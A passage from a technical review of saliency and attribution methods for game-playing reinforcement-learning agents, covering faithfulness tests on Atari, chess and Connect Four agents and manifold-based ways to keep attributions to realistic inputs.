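| Change to the score | Object saliency | Blur saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but by the p-values in its appendix, all are significant at the 0.05 level except the correlation for the fixed score. The correlations are still weak, and even the largest, 0.286, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variance. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because after an early death Atrey and colleagues held the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, which makes the two fall together.

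They took these results as evidence that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps went with very different play. But the maps were right that the agent used the score, though they didn't show how. If the network had ignored those pixels, its reward would not have dropped.

If the agent treated the score as a clock, displaying a wrong score would lead it to make the wrong moves. The digits would still determine those moves, so a faithful map should still highlight them. We would therefore expect a weak correlation between lost reward and changed saliency from a faithful map, but also from an edge detector, which would highlight the digits whatever they were. Drawing the same maps for an agent with random weights would have helped to distinguish the two.

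### Moving the enemies

Enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested the third explanation, that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and remeasured their saliency. The table shows the range of correlations between distance and saliency. A negative value means that closer enemies were brighter.

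| Map | Ordinary play | Enemies moved by the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Jacobian | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

The first range leaves out a value of −0.298 that the paper gives for one enemy, because it does not fit its p-value of 0.35 and is probably a misprint for −0.030.

The paper's conclusion that there is no substantial correlation is too strong for the blur maps in ordinary play, where closer enemies were slightly brighter in all five cases. The viewers' impression therefore had some basis, but once the experimenter controlled the distance, the effect disappeared for all but the enemy with the most data, which had a correlation of −0.126. The correlations of 0 for the Jacobian maps are hard to interpret because the paper also gives each a p-value of 0, although a correlation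 of exactly 0 should have a p-value of 1. They may reflect a constant map or an error in the calculation.

Again, the explanation could be wrong even if the maps are right. Tosch and colleagues tested an Amidar agent by changing how the enemies move. The enemies normally follow fixed loops, but in the altered games they followed a different rule, turned at random, or chased the player when they saw it. When the enemies also started close to the player and the agent could not jump over them, it died quickly under every rule except the one it had trained with. Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents may memorise the enemies' paths rather than learn to avoid enemies. Such an agent would have little use for the distance to an enemy, so a faithful saliency map would show that distance has little effect.

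The fixed loops also complicate the experiment. Tosch and colleagues point out that wherever the experimenter puts an enemy on such a loop, it jumps back to its usual path at the next step. If that happened in the saliency test, each altered frame could occur in normal play, but the sequence of frames could not.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not as explanations. Maier and colleagues cite the study as showing that popular explanations of Atari agents do not hold up. This is fair for the three explanations tested, but Atrey and colleagues chose them because the behaviour was atypical, interesting or popular, so we can't infer from the study how often such explanations fail.

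### Adding up relevance by object

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had taken a different approach to Breakout. They saved a deep Q-network 200 times during training and drew an LRP map for every saved version on the same recorded frames. They then reduced each map to one number per object:

relative relevance = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

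A value of 1 means the object's pixels receive as much relevance as the average pixel. Over six training runs, the ball gained relevance first, then the paddle. The tunnel began to gain relevance after roughly 40 rounds of training and levelled off at about round 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had developed a tunnel-digging strategy.

The timing is well supported, because the frames never changed and the pattern appeared in repeated runs. The strategy is less certain, because they counted cleared bricks as a tunnel only in the leftmost and rightmost columns, and they did not move the tunnel to see whether the agent would aim for it. They tested a photograph classifier more strictly in the same paper. LRP maps suggested that it recognised horses by a source tag in the corner. Cutting out the tag weakened the classification, and adding one to a photograph of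 a car changed the answer to "horse".

Their agent also had a weakness that didn't show in its score. Late in the game, if it lost the ball while the paddle was away from the centre, it kept trying to move right instead of launching a new ball, until one of its occasional random actions got it out of this state. An agent can therefore look strategic on ordinary frames and still fail in a simple situation it rarely meets.

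### Four algorithms, four games

Beylier and colleagues turned these totals into a method for comparing agents. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Of the four algorithms, A2C and PPO train actor-critic agents, and DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values. All the agents had the same network up to the final layer.

For each agent, they took 50 inputs in which every object of interest was visible and none overlapped. They used LRP to find the units in the last hidden layer that together carried 90 per cent of the relevance. They then traced each unit's relevance back to the pixels and added it up over each object.

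In Breakout, relevance soon shifted away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and paddle for all four kinds of agent, before their performance improved noticeably. Later, about 60 per cent of relevance fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. Performance doesn't explain the gap, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400 points while DQN scored around 200.

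The object totals differed between algorithms in all four games. The separation between groups ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means they are fully separate.

Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it affected none of the agents. The maps had pointed to a weakness that was not visible in the agents' scores on the original game.

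To look for the cause, they also varied the size of the replay buffer, where DQN and QR-DQN store past experience to train on repeatedly. With a larger buffer, the share of relevance on the bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because only the buffer size changed. But there were only three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

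### Two balls in Pong

In a second test, Beylier and colleagues built two versions of Pong with two balls. In one, the second ball was a distraction that earned nothing. In the other, the agent gained a point for returning it and lost one for missing it. Agents trained with the distraction placed more relevance on the first ball, and agents rewarded for both placed more on the second.

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) checked this against behaviour in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*. They generated 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment but further apart than the paddle's length, so the agent could hit only one. In the later study, 20 agents from each version took this test, and they mostly hit the ball with more relevance. Agents trained with the distraction still sometimes hit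 the useless ball, which fits the relevance that remained on it. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

The test supports the maps, but the rewards could explain much of the agreement. Rewarding the second ball makes an agent go for it and should also make the network respond to it, so even a crude map might rank the balls correctly. A stricter test would be whether, among agents trained with the same rewards, those whose maps show more relevance on the second ball also hit it more often.

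The size of the effect depends on how researchers turn a map into a number. The 2024 paper averaged relevance over an object's pixels instead of summing it and found only a slight preference for the second ball among agents rewarded for both.

### Do other saliency maps agree?

Agreement between methods matters here because both groups used LRP's z-plus rule in all but the first layer. Sixt and colleagues showed that this rule can produce maps that hardly depend on a network's later layers, so the totals may reflect what the early layers detect more than how the agent chooses its actions.

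In their LRP maps, Beylier and colleagues divided the first layer's relevance in proportion to the squared weights, ignoring the brightness of the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose the same rule so that the black background could receive relevance too. The focus on visible objects in both groups' maps is therefore not just a result of multiplying by the input at the last step.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur saliency, using five agents per algorithm in the Atari games. All three methods showed the strong focus of DQN and QR-DQN agents on the bricks and ranked the two Pong balls in the same order as LRP. But SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. In the custom Pong games, all three placed over 60 per cent of their saliency on the background.

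The agreement was weaker in a task outside Atari, where agents used a simulated arm to press coloured buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons placed more relevance on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones. Plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

### Why totals can succeed where single frames fail

Suppose speckle in a gradient map adds an average of 0.01 to the absolute value at every pixel. If the bricks cover 1,000 pixels and the ball covers 4, the speckle adds 10 to the bricks' total and only 0.04 to the ball's. In a single agent's map, the bricks would seem important even if the agent ignored them. But if the bricks total 12 in one agent's map and 30 in another's, and the speckle is equally strong in both, the difference of 18 must come from something other than speckle.

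Comparing the same object across agents also removes much of the effect of its size and colour. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball's share of relevance was much higher even before training. It is therefore safer to conclude that DQN agents place more relevance on the bricks than A2C agents do, and riskier to conclude that DQN agents rely more on the bricks than on the ball.

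The claims are also more modest. "These agents depend more on the bricks than those" can be tested directly, whereas "the agent is aiming at the tunnel" describes a plan that extends over many frames. A total for each object can't represent such a plan, show which property of the bricks matters, or capture relations between objects, such as the distance to an enemy or the speed of a ball. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of objects can bias the result and hide such relations.

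The comparison also depends on speckle being equally strong in the agents compared. If training with a large replay buffer gave a network larger arbitrary slopes at the brick pixels, the brick total would rise even if the bricks had no more influence on ordinary play.

The recolouring test can't rule this out, because Breakout never draws bricks in the new colours. Recolouring is a distortion by Atrey and colleagues' definition, since the game state stays the same. A network with large gradients in unrealistic directions could produce a bright saliency map and also collapse when the colours change, just as the altered loan model passed a removal test that shared its flaw. The collapse proves that DQN agents are sensitive to the colour of the bricks, but not that the bricks guide their moves in a normal game. Similarly, the steady play of A2C and PPO doesn't prove that those agents ignore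 which bricks are missing.

An experimenter could test this by removing bricks in patterns that occur in ordinary play and measuring how much each agent's choice of action changes. If DQN agents respond more than A2C agents to these changes too, the maps show something that matters in normal play.

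## How do saliency methods score on game-playing agents?

No saliency method does best in every numerical comparison on game-playing agents. The rankings change with the game, the output being explained, and the colour used to hide pixels. The most detailed Atari benchmark did not include gradient methods, so most of the numerical evidence about them comes from a master's thesis on Breakout and a study of Connect Four.

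### Five perturbation methods on four games

Huber and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods, all of which alter the frame and record how the network's outputs change:

- Occlusion sensitivity slides a small patch of one colour over the frame and measures how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
- Blur saliency is the method of Greydanus and colleagues.
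- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain.
- SARFA tries to pick out the regions that matter to the chosen action in particular.

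They first applied the parameter-randomisation test to 1,000 states of each game. Most maps changed substantially as random weights replaced the learned ones, but blur saliency maps depended little on the output layer, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Hiding regions with black instead of blur made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

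Some algebra suggests why. The last layer of a deep Q-network is linear, so if a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh, it changes the Q-values by WΔh, where each row of W holds one action's weights. Blur saliency scores ½‖WΔh‖². If we replace W with independent random weights of mean 0 and variance σ², the expected score for m actions is

½ m σ² ‖Δh‖²

So with random output weights, the map mostly shows how much each blur changes the last hidden layer. The trained agent's map will look similar unless its learned weights amplify some directions of Δh much more than others. The change in a single action's value depends much more on that action's particular weights. Huber and colleagues likewise suggest that the original score measures a general change in the output layer. Such a map can show which regions affect the agent's outputs, but not which ones led it to choose one action over another.

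### The fill changes the ranking

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, in which they restored a hidden frame 84 pixels at a time. They hid pixels by making them black or giving them random brightness, and tracked the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage. The table gives the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, with higher scores being better. It includes extra runs in which they changed how occlusion and SARFA alter the frame.

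| Map | Q-value, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur saliency | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
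| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

On the Q-value, occlusion with black patches did far better than a random map when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used random brightness. With grey patches, the result was reversed. This is probably because random brightness averages out to mid-grey, so a network that combines many pixels may respond to a grey patch much as it does to noise. Blurring is meant to avoid the choice of colour, but SARFA with blur did well on the advantage only when the test used random brightness.

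In the original runs with random fill, random maps had the highest advantage scores in both Frostbite (0.40 to 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 to 0.87). These leads were tiny compared with the standard deviations, which were above 1 and above 3 respectively. The results suggest that the other maps did no better than chance on this measure.

The Q-value scores are also hard to interpret as measures of faithfulness. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the one for the original frame, so every curve ends at 1, and a map that immediately restored the agent's full estimate would score about 1. A score of 3.08 means the Q-values for partly hidden frames averaged about three times the value for the original frame. A few states with small original values could account for much of this, since the standard deviation was 3.2. But a map can evidently score well by highlighting pixels that raise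 the Q-value in frames the game would never produce.

The best method also depended on which output was being explained. With black fill, SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout, while occlusion did best on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. The score display helps predict the value of the state, which is part of the Q-value, but is little help in choosing which way to move. The other methods regularly highlighted the display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures.

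The ranking also depends on computing time. Huber and colleagues tested 4,918 combinations of settings, chose among them using the insertion test itself, and ruled out any that took more than three seconds per map. Occlusion with single-pixel patches scored 6.76 in tuning but was too slow, so they used two-pixel patches, which had scored 2.33.

### How SARFA isolates one action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). In one of its chess positions, White's best move is a bishop move, and the white queen plays no part in the tactic. Removing the queen lowers the value of every move, so methods that add up changes over all the moves mark the queen as important.

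SARFA converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action's probability falls when part of the input changes. This is Δp, which the paper calls specificity. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the rest, and measures how much their relative probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. This gives the second term, relevance:

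K = 1 / (1 + D)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent's Q-values for left, right and stay are 2, 1 and 1, so it goes left. The table shows what happens when we hide each of three regions. The third column is half the sum of the squared changes in the Q-values, as in blur saliency.

| Effect of hiding the region | New Q-values | Sum over all actions | SARFA |
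|---|---|---|---|
| Every action loses 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Left loses 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Right gains 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 0.46 |

SARFA gives the first region a score of 0, as intended. It is also unaffected by any function of the input added equally to every logit, whereas such a function can distort gradient and blur maps. But the third region still scores highest, even though hiding it affects only an action the agent did not take. The relevance term lowers its score only from 0.50 to 0.46.

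Whether that score should be lower is debatable. Puri and colleagues want the map to leave out a pawn whose removal would make another move more attractive. But if an agent goes left, and hiding a region makes it go right instead, the content of that region is part of why it chose left over right.

### Gradient methods on Breakout

In a master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) compared gradient and perturbation methods on two deep Q-network agents, a weak one that averaged 38 points and a strong one that averaged 380. At every step of a game, Helmboldt computed a saliency map, blacked out the top-ranked pixels, and let the agent act on the altered frame. The table gives the share of the frame that had to be blacked out before the agent's reward first fell to 5 per cent of its usual level. Helmboldt tested blacking out up to 10 per cent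 of the frame.

| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME, Quickshift patches | not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb patches | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

For the strong agent, blacking out about 35 of the 7,056 pixel positions was enough with LRP, compared with about 106 with the plain gradient. The LRP deletions removed the whole ball and a few pixels of the paddle, while the plain-gradient deletions removed the ball in only some frames. This test is more realistic than most deletion tests because Breakout's background is black, so a frame with the ball blacked out looks much like one from just after the agent loses a ball.

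The thesis has no random maps for comparison, but a more useful baseline would be a program that finds the ball without using the network. Any agent that plays Breakout well needs to see the ball, so such a program might score as well as LRP. However, Helmboldt's version of LRP treats every input pixel as if it had the value 1, so its focus on the ball doesn't come only from multiplying by brightness.

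SmoothGrad mostly highlighted the empty area below the bricks, which is already black, so painting it black changes nothing. The result therefore shows that SmoothGrad didn't rank the ball highly, but not whether the agent was sensitive to the background.

The poor results for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM may also come from how Helmboldt implemented them. The pseudo-code differentiates a loss rather than the Q-value. The loss compares the network's outputs with a target that contains the chosen action's Q-value and 0 for every other action. The chosen action's output already equals its target, so if the loss is a squared error, that action contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map and, when the noise is small, little to the SmoothGrad map. The maps would then mostly describe actions the agent did not choose.

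Helmboldt ran only one game for each method and level of pixel removal, and the curves for the weak agent were erratic. The 0.3 per cent for LRP comes from a brief dip, and the weak agent sometimes scored twice its usual reward after Helmboldt removed pixels that SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM had ranked highly.

RISE and LIME both highlighted blocks of bricks instead of the ball. Blacking out these bricks ruined the strong agent's play even though the ball and paddle were still visible. Both kinds of map had therefore found pixels the agent needed, and Helmboldt recommends using LRP together with RISE for this reason. But the bricks were still in the game, so the ball would bounce off what looked like empty space. This mismatch may explain the agent's poor play as much as any use it makes of the bricks in a normal game.

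### A network trained to draw the maps

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a second network, VisionMask, to produce the saliency maps. It outputs one mask per action, and the agent's weights stay fixed. The training aims to make the agent choose the same action when given only the pixels the mask keeps, and favour no action when given only the rest. It also aims to keep the mask small. Masks for the other actions should lead the agent away from the chosen one.

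Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Enduro, Super Mario Bros., the shooting game VizDoom and a driving simulator, against five other methods, none of them gradient-based. The table gives the Ms. Pac-Man results as percentages. Accuracy is the share of frames on which the agent chooses the same action after seeing the frame through the map. Explainer is an earlier method that also trains a network to draw masks, originally for image classifiers.

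| Method | Accuracy (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 98.7 | 17.0 | 62.8 |
| Explainer | 97.6 | 19.6 | 59.2 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 26.2 | 45.7 |
| LIME | 84.5 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| Blur saliency | 46.1 | 39.1 | 14.2 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 |

VisionMask had the best score on all three measures in every environment, except on deletion in Super Mario Bros., where RISE did better with 18.9 against VisionMask's 20.4. Some margins were small. In Seaquest, for example, VisionMask scored 6.4 on deletion and SARFA scored 7.6.

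The accuracy figures are weak evidence of faithfulness. VisionMask was trained for almost exactly what they measure, while blur saliency and SARFA were not designed to produce masks. A map of all 1s would score 100 per cent, because it would leave the frame unchanged. RISE's maps come close to this by spreading their values almost evenly over the frame, which probably explains much of its 92.6 per cent.

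Insertion and deletion are less directly tied to the training goal, but the pseudo-code in the 2024 version of *Why the Agent Made that Decision* fills hidden pixels with the same kind of reference value that VisionMask uses in training. When Zuo and colleagues changed this value from the game's background to black, the insertion score for Super Mario Bros. fell from 67.5 to 51.7, but the deletion score improved from 20.4 to 16.8.

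Training a mask on the agent's responses also creates a risk that the mask's shape triggers the action. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) gives an example from an image classifier. Several methods searched for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the label "bird" when the remaining pixels were random. The sets they found formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. VisionMask fills hidden areas with background instead of noise, which may reduce this risk, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

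Zuo and colleagues give more direct evidence. In one frame of Seaquest, VisionMask highlighted a shark behind the submarine. When they removed the shark, the agent stopped firing. In Enduro, removing a highlighted car made the agent accelerate. The altered images look much like frames the games could produce, so these tests are closer to changing the game itself, though each involves a single frame.

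### What people's judgements measure

Puri and colleagues also tested whether maps help people solve chess puzzles. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players and showed each puzzle either without a map or with one of three kinds of map. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

| | No map | SARFA | Blur saliency's formula | Object saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
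| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps clearly helped the players, and the other two kinds seem to have misled them. But the players would have benefited just as much if a chess master who knew nothing about how Stockfish works had marked the key pieces in each puzzle. The study measures whether a map points to the solution, which is useful but isn't the same as whether the map is faithful to how Stockfish chooses its move.

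User ratings are even less informative. Zuo and colleagues asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand an agent's decisions, and over 89 per cent found them helpful. The participants saw no other maps, and they could not have known whether the maps were correct. In a 2021 user study, Huber, Weitz and others tested an LRP-type method by measuring people's mental models of an agent, their trust and their satisfaction. In their later benchmark, Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone might measure how convincing maps look rather than how well they match the agent's reasoning.

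Wäldchen and colleagues point out that when a map looks strange, people can't tell whether the saliency method is wrong or the network itself works in a strange way.

Comparing maps with human gaze has the same weakness. Beylier and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Guo and others in which the perturbation maps of Atari agents became more like human gaze as training improved the agents' play. This trend is more informative than a single match, because the output of a program that only detects objects would not change as the agent learned. But an agent may play well using something other than what people look at, and a faithful map of that agent would match human gaze poorly. Maier and colleagues call eye-tracking a behavioural surrogate, because it does not reveal the machine's own computation.

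### Agents that learn to play with missing information

Wäldchen and colleagues avoided unrealistic inputs by training agents on inputs with missing information. The agents played Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four of their own. The network receives the positions of each player's pieces and a record of which squares are free. During training, the researchers hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces but left their positions visible, so the input always showed which moves were legal.

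The agent had trained with up to half of the colours hidden. With all colours visible, it matched 39 of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game, the same number as an agent that had never trained with hidden colours. Against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, it won 66 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for the other agent.

Each pair of saliency methods was then compared over 1,000 head-to-head games. At every turn, the player's method ranked the pieces by their importance to the move the agent favoured on the full board. The agent then chose its actual move seeing the colours of only the top-ranked half of the pieces, so a method that picked out useful pieces would win more games.

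DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT), guided backpropagation and a method that searches directly for the pieces that preserve the agent's choice did about equally well. The plain gradient, ε-LRP and deep Taylor decomposition formed a weaker second group. SmoothGrad did worst. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this may be because its noisy copies are not valid boards.

The result for guided backpropagation is striking, given that the method can largely redraw its input. All pieces have the same brightness in the input, and the test compares only the scores of occupied squares, so merely copying the board should give every piece about the same score and make the top-scoring piece almost random. The scores from guided backpropagation must therefore partly reflect what the agent had learned.

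Wäldchen and colleagues also collected 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90 per cent sure of a winning move, and treated the three pieces that the move would complete into a line of four as the correct explanation. The plain gradient, DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and ε-LRP were all much better at finding these pieces than Shapley values estimated by sampling, even though Shapley values have a firmer theoretical basis. The sampling method still found at least two of the three pieces on at least 75 per cent of the boards.

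This is good evidence that a plain gradient can identify what matters in a decision, even though it measures the effect of changing a piece's colour by a tiny amount, which the game doesn't allow. But the known answer assumes that the agent chose the move because of that line. The move might also have blocked an opponent or completed a second line.

Training a network on inputs with hidden information doesn't guarantee sensible outputs for such inputs either. A third agent was trained with up to all of the colours hidden, but when more than half were hidden, its choices were essentially random in many positions. Wäldchen and colleagues think that the best move becomes ill-defined with so little information, and that the training didn't push the agent strongly enough towards treating all moves as equally likely.

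The ranking comes from one agent in a game with 42 squares. It may not hold for Atari agents, which take thousands of pixels as input and are usually not trained with missing information.

### A console with known wiring

Maier and colleagues built their differentiable version of the Atari console in 2026 to provide a complex system whose workings are fully known. In principle, researchers can check a gradient explanation of the console against its program and circuits.

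In the Space Invaders example described earlier, the naive gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero. A saliency map based on it would be blank, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

Interpolating between the cannon's positions solved this problem without changing the game's frames. Maier and colleagues also used the interpolation to find which joystick direction would move the cannon right. The derivative was 35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down, as it should be. The researchers call these values surrogate gradients because they are not derivatives of the console's actual step-by-step behaviour. The surrogate gradients are useful here because the researchers could check them against how the console works.

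This example is about explaining the console, not an agent that plays on it. Maier and colleagues propose using the console to rank saliency methods in future work, but have not done so. Even a complete description of how the joystick moves the cannon doesn't show which pixels a trained network uses to select joystick moves. For an agent, the experimenter still has to supply the known answer, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels.

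## Can an attribution be confined to realistic inputs?

Researchers can partly confine an attribution to realistic inputs by projecting the gradient onto the data manifold, integrating it along a path of realistic images, or filling removed regions with generated content. These methods need a second model that describes the data, and that model's errors affect the saliency map. Even with a perfect second model, some of these methods assign importance to parts of the input that the network ignores.

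### Projecting the gradient

Anders and colleagues proved that a network's maps can be manipulated. As a remedy, they proposed displaying only the gradient's projection onto the tangent space of the data manifold at the input. Two networks that agree on every realistic input have the same tangent gradients, so an exact projection gives them the same map.

In their loan example, where taxes are always 0.4 times income, the original and the altered weights both project to about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. The discrimination is visible again, but the map also assigns some importance to taxes, which the original model never used.

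Anders and colleagues had to estimate the tangent space for images. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours were different pictures rather than slight variations of it. They instead trained an autoencoder for each CIFAR10 class and took the directions in which the decoder's output changed most, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Their justification for this method assumes an autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly, and they have no proof for a real one.

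They also trained networks to make the projected map itself show the number 42. The projected maps moved towards this target much less than ordinary maps did, even when training gave the target more than twice as much weight. If the projection were exact, an attacker could not change the tangent gradient without also changing the network's outputs on real data.

Errors in the estimated tangent space distort the projected gradient most when the normal part of the gradient is large, which is also when projection is most needed. In the earlier example of g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), with data on the line x₁ = x₂, the tangent part of the gradient has a length of 0.71 and the normal part 14.8. If the estimated line is off by 5 degrees, the projected gradient either is almost three times too long or points the wrong way, depending on the direction of the error.

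### Following the data along a path

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a reference input to the real one, and most points on that line are unrealistic. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes the same problem in genetics. Rounding each value to a valid one doesn't solve it, because the resulting combination may still not occur in any individual in the data. The paper therefore builds its paths from observed data.

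For photographs, researchers usually generate the images along the path. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, trained a variational autoencoder on pictures of pets and flowers. They placed a row of codes between those of the reference and the real image, then adjusted the row by gradient descent to minimise the sum of the squared differences between successive decoded images. The result approximates a geodesic, the shortest route along the surface of images that the decoder can produce. In one example, the area around a dog's nose appeared before the rest of the picture, whereas a straight path from a black image brightens every pixel at once.

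The manifold version's maps were harder to manipulate. Zaher and colleagues altered photographs so that their integrated-gradients maps would resemble another picture's map. The structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.35 to 0.48 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.71 to 0.91 for the manifold version. However, the attacks targeted ordinary integrated gradients, so they don't show how well the manifold version would resist an attack designed for it.

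The method also changes which classifier the maps explain, because Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. The autoencoder could not reproduce the all-black and all-white images that serve as references, so they added such images to its training data. As a result, the learned manifold includes images that are not realistic pictures of pets.

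*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other versions, including one that generates its path with a diffusion model. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which proposes another generated path, warns that a path can leave the data manifold even if the images along it look realistic. The paper's numerical check confirms only that the path follows the generative model, not that real data occur along it.

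Even a path made up entirely of realistic inputs may not remove the original ambiguity. For g, integrated gradients gives the two pixels 11 and −10 along the data line, and any other path would give the same values because the gradient of g is the same everywhere. Projecting the gradient at each step would remove the influence of slopes perpendicular to the data.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also integrate along geodesics, but they define distance by the network's gradients. Their path avoids regions where the output changes steeply, but it need not stay near real images. On 100 photographs, hiding the pixels their method ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more than hiding those ranked highest by ordinary integrated gradients, with scores of 0.27 and 0.21. Their method took about 840 seconds per image, compared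 with one second for ordinary integrated gradients.

Salek and Enguehard also present a theorem that positive and negative contributions never cancel along such a geodesic. The function g is a counterexample, because its contributions are 11 and −10 along every path. Their experiments also give some reason to doubt that staying near the data is enough. On artificial data with two features, a path through neighbouring data points scored 0.470, slightly below the straight line's 0.487, and a random attribution scored 0.299.

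### Filling gaps with realistic content

Methods that remove parts of the input can replace them with plausible values. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* describes two such methods for time series, FIT and WinIT. Both replace a value with one drawn from a model of which values are likely given the others, then measure how much the prediction changes.

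Shapley values require a similar choice. To calculate them, we reveal the features one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average over every order. This requires an expected output for inputs that are only partly known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, which can produce impossible combinations. The conditional version averages over realistic inputs that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions give the same values only when the features are independent.

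*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* gives two ways to estimate conditional Shapley values. One uses a generative model to fill in the unknown features, and the other trains a network to predict the expected output directly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) describes having to make such estimates as a disadvantage of conditional values compared with interventional ones. Exact calculation is also slow. Even for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the method in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, and an Atari frame has 7,056 pixels.

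One way to reduce the number of features is to group them. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series such as heart recordings. It divides each heartbeat into the named waves cardiologists recognise, and treats each wave as a group of features such as its height and width. When a feature is missing, GRAIL draws a replacement value from reference data, by default normal recordings, and a generative model redraws the wave. GRAIL then computes Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features.

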